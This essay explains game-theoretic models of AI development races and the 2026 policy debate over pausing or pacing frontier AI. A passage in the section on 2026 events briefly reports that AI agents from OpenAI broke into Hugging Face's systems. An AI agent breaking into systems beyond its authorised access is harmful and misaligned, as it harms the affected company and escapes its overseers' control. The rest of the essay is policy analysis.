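At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but found it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks, then work out when two rival firms would stop voluntarily.

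### When each firm can see the other stop

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed. Either can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. Pushing the most advanced technology further also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk disappears once both firms stop developing.

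Going a little further raises all of a firm's future profits by a small percentage, but puts all of them at risk. A firm whose rival has stopped therefore carries on only while

growth of its profit from going further > hazard rate

Suppose better technology by itself raises a firm's profit by 30% a year, and a firm that pulls ahead of a level rival gains another 50% a year by taking its customers. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and rises by about half every year, so it reaches 80% after three and a half years. If one firm stops then, the other sees it and has no reason to continue, because the hazard cancels the whole gain. The first firm can foresee this, so it does not fear falling behind if it stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms never continue past this point in equilibrium.

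The firms still stop late. If they could agree on a date to stop, the customers they take from each other would cancel out, and both would stop after one year, when the hazard rate reached 30%. The chance of disaster is 22% by then and 78% after three and a half years.

The limit also depends on the danger ending when development does. If the existing technology stays dangerous, stopping protects a firm only from the extra danger of going further. For that case, Fudenberg and Koh replace the hazard rate in the comparison with

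yearly increase in the hazard rate / (discount rate + hazard rate)

With a discount rate of 10%, this never exceeds 40% in the example, so evenly matched firms gaining 80% a year would never have to stop. Firms that already face a severe danger have little future profit left to protect.

### When the news arrives late

Now suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that disaster strikes after one year on average (a hazard rate of 1 a year). Developing it further raises a firm's own profit by 50% a year and cuts its rival's by 25% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. A firm's future is worth 10 years of current profit if both stop immediately, 1.18 years if both race forever, and 0.74 years if it stops and its rival never does.

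A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice, stopping first is worth less than racing, so an endless race can sustain itself. If the hazard rate is 0.6 a year, the limit is seven years. These limits are long because racing is so dangerous that even a late response from the rival is worth a lot.

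Faster news rules out an endless race between two rational firms, but each may still hold out for a while because it would rather stop second and keep the lead it builds before learning that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news travels fast enough, the extra distance the firms go shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

### When a rival might never stop

The results so far assume that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops. They call this type "crazy", though a developer who believed the danger was zero would behave the same way.

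Suppose each firm thinks there is only one chance in twelve that its rival is rational. With the same numbers as before, its options have these values:

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Race until the rival is known to have stopped | Stop first, if a rational rival follows on hearing | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
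| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, rational firms can either stop together, because waiting for proof takes too long, or race forever, because neither wants to stop first. With a delay of one year, waiting for proof is the better choice. Each firm waits for the other, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of three months, stopping first is worth more than racing forever, so certain disaster is no longer an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 55%.

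As monitoring improves, the risk of disaster therefore rises and then falls. In this example, disaster is certain when the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, so monitoring that shortens the delay from four years to one increases the risk.

A firm that gives its rival only a one-in-twelve chance of being rational is extremely distrustful. If a rival is as likely to be rational as not and the delay is one year, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 1.5%. Firms need more trust when the danger is milder, because racing then harms them less. With a one-year delay, they can avoid certain disaster if they think the chance that their rival is rational is above 11% when the hazard rate is 1 a year, and above 25% when it is 0.6.

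### Pausing and starting again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can resume development after a pause, as real developers can. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only while the leading technology is ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

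Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 40% and cuts its rival's by 30%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows by an extra half of 10%, or 5% a year. A firm that compares racing with pacing against a rival that always races stands to lose half of 40%, or 20% a year. These two figures determine what happens, if the hazard rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety:

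| Hazard rate | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5% to 20% a year | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 20% a year | A firm would rather slow down, at least for a while, even if its rival races |

Hassabis and Amodei described the middle case, in which each firm would slow down if the others did. When the danger is moderate, the outcome can therefore depend on whether firms expect each other to slow down.

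Developers can also keep a powerful new model secret. With a discount rate of 12% and a hazard rate of 6%, the firms can keep pacing only if each learns of the other's new internal models within about 11 months. At a hazard rate of 8%, the limit is about 32 months. A longer delay lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. Anthropic had held back some finished models for up to a few months when METR reported on them, which is within both limits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay further. More openness never hurts in this model, because neither firm doubts that the other is rational.

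### Is racing the only rational choice?

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players can each launch artificial general intelligence. Suppose they face the earlier bad bet, with a prize of 100 and a 40% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 200, plus a launch cost of 10. The player who launches expects 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, which is still better than the −80 expected by a player who waits while the other launches.

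Making the disaster ten times worse changes the two values to −750 and −800, but launching is still better by 50 because the disaster lowers both values by the same amount. Tan concludes that fear of disaster does not restrain the race and that racing is the only rational choice.

The size of the disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that the rival launches if the player waits. If neither launches, nobody suffers the disaster. Suppose waiting leads the rival to launch with probability q, and otherwise leaves both players at zero. Waiting is then worth −80q, which is better than the −30 from launching if q is below 37.5%. With the larger disaster, waiting is better if q is below about 94%. The size of the disaster therefore matters unless the rival is almost certain to launch. It also matters in Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons, where a country that does not strike first survives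 and a more destructive war does deter an attack.

A developer also has more reason to stop if its rivals can respond by stopping too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop because each expects the other to see it and follow. In Tan's model, each player decides only once whether to launch, so holding back cannot lead others to do the same.

An earlier RAND model found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan argues that his result differs because RAND's players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also mid-race and can still stop. Tan's result depends on his assumption that the rival will go ahead whatever a developer does. This may be realistic in the last weeks before a launch, but it is much less so years earlier.

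*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same assumption about countries. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. If each country adds 10 units of capability a year and ψ is 1, a country that pauses alone loses 10 units of security a year, but neither loses any if both pause.

Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If the player puts the chance of disaster at 50% for the rival's launch and 40% for its own, being second is worth −100 instead of −80, and a worse disaster widens the difference. Tan therefore expects that a limited accident, or "warning shot", could speed up the race if every developer trusts itself most. By contrast, in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, firms stop sooner when they learn that the hazard is higher.

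### What one laboratory can do, and what takes all of them

Remedies act on different causes of haste. Gan compares several in his model of three laboratories, each of which wants to finish first and bears only part of the danger it creates. The durations in the second and third rows come from putting his research shares into his formula for arrival dates.

| Change | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
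|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory slows to the pace of a common rule | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Every laboratory spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| A head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

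If one laboratory almost stops its research, it achieves 27% of what a common rule would. Its rivals slow down a little, but they still compete with each other. A voluntary pledge by all three laboratories would be unstable, because at the common pace each could gain by speeding up again.

Immediate publication would work as well as the common rule in this model. If every laboratory shared its findings on capabilities at once, none could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer improve its odds of winning. Publication would also remove the other distortion, which arises because a laboratory with private findings gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the extra danger. When all three share their findings, each gets only a third of the benefit of its own speed, in proportion to the danger it bears.

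This seems to contradict Bobtcheff and colleagues, who found that publishing negative results makes firms launch earlier. In their model the first firm to launch still takes the whole market, while Gan's laboratories would all arrive together. Gan acknowledges that in practice laboratories may publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The leading laboratories have recently become more secretive.

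Developers would have less reason to race if the prize for coming first were smaller. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of what the laboratories have at stake lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Making a head start count half as much has about the same effect. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share very large profits from AI. In his example, launching first would no longer be worthwhile if the runner-up were guaranteed 42% of the prize. Rules that make it easy for customers to change suppliers should also make an early lead less decisive.

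Tan's other remedy is to require developers to deposit money before launching, which they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate. To make the launcher account for the harm to both players, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a disaster, or 400 in the example. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help with accidents that people survive, and they would not reduce the prize for being first.

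### Holding a firm to its own plan

None of these remedies is designed for present bias. In the earlier testing example, a present-biased firm scheduled a month of tests, then cancelled them on the day they were due to start so that it could launch immediately. A binding waiting period, set before the model is ready, would make the firm carry out its plan. A firm that knows it is present-biased would welcome such a rule even if its rival did not have to follow it.

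That changes if the rival has a 20% chance of getting there first. Testing before launch, for a reward of 70, is then worth 56, less than the 60 from launching at once, so a rule that makes only one firm test harms that firm even by its own long-run preferences. If the rule binds both firms, neither can be overtaken while testing, and testing is worth the full 70. A common waiting period can therefore address both causes of haste.

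A waiting period that a firm can cancel on its own would do much less to slow development than a binding one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development, as competitors continued theirs. Rivalry alone can explain that decision, so it is evidence that one-sided promises are weak, but not that present bias causes the haste. If the laboratories were steadily impatient rather than present-biased, they would also agree only to a short wait, so only an outside authority would choose a long one.

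### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. It had 1,386 signatures by September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the same month, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

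Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace followed on 12 September. Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls two days later, saying the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax".

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or provisions on the speed of AI development.

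Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from hurrying. Audits could reduce the danger by raising spending on safety, but in his model racing laboratories respond by moving faster, which cancels part of the reduction. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once the laboratories had sped up. Gan's model does not measure how well the audits would work. Audits could also help laboratories see what their rivals are doing, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but the companies do not have to publish the results.

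Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals for legislation:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access"
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
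- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

The first two mainly affect safety, like the accord, though blocking a model also delays it. The evaluators could help rivals learn sooner that someone is racing. Only the waiting period limits speed directly. If each model had to help build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year, however fast AI became at research. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own new models, with an exception for safety work. That would allow 26 generations a year, so it limits speed very little.

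Anthropic also said it would extend its six-week delay in training its next model if its safety work was not ready. Rivals can learn more from the delay than from the remarks in January, because a firm that intended to race could have made the same remarks without delaying anything. The delay is a small-scale version of what Fudenberg and Koh call stopping first, and its value depends on whether others respond. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, before Amodei announced the delay, so these releases were not a response to it.

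Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A milder bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Would a speed limit protect the leaders?

When he dismissed the September calls, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them. In the theory of racing, firms have a reason to ask for such rules because a limit on everyone can leave each firm better off than a race. David Sacks was more suspicious. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they already led the industry and could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that their legal liability for damaging cyberattacks and their customers' wish for reliable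 products already gave them good reasons to do so.

Sacks has a point about two firms that can see each other, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stop without a government. But the two companies also have to consider Google, and in Gan's model most of the danger remains when rivals don't take part. Sacks also urged the two to "agree not to build" superintelligence while objecting to any suspension of antitrust law. Antitrust authorities look for just this kind of agreement, in which competitors hold back a product. Gan notes that American guidance calls for judging joint research and standard-setting case by case, and thinks a research limit should be treated differently from an agreement on prices or output.

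A common limit would suit the companies, as critics say. Gan defines his common rule as the pace that maximises the companies' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out what customers lose by getting better AI later, but it also leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which give the public a reason to prefer an even slower pace. The companies' interest in a limit is therefore weak evidence about whether the public would gain from one.

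Whether the rules hurt small competitors depends on how lawmakers write them. A $50 million safety audit would cost a company with $5 billion in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million half. The Frontier Act avoids much of this problem. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed assessors for continuous checks.

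Its author worries more about a shortage of assessors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that Sacks made a similar complaint in August, when he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices known for their queues. The leading laboratories are so close together that a long queue could decide which one arrives first. A waiting period of fixed length avoids this because it delays every model equally. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei, who says a lot about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

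### Would it help foreign rivals?

Sacks also predicts that China will win if the United States requires approval for new models. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their speed, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Gan's common rule, with a delay of up to a year, would use up all of it but would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

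But Chinese developers might slow down too, because part of their progress comes from distilling American models. The rest of their progress would continue, so the American lead would still shrink, but by less than the length of the delay.

This objection also conflicts with the one that limits protect incumbents, because a limit that lets followers catch up does not protect the leaders. Both objections can be true only if the rules hold back small American companies but not Chinese ones, as a badly designed licensing system might.

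Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that an American rush could provoke it into trying. They fear that the United States could lose the resulting race, and that the race could also cause a war or leave humans unable to control AI. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and in cooperation with others.

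If they are right, China's speed depends partly on what the United States does, so China might slow down if the United States did. If China would go ahead regardless, the situation is closer to Tan's model. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that an agreement between the two countries would be harder to sustain than one between American companies, because each government finds it harder to see what the other's laboratories are doing and has less reason to trust the other. Partial monitoring could then be worse than none, since each side might wait for proof that the other had stopped.
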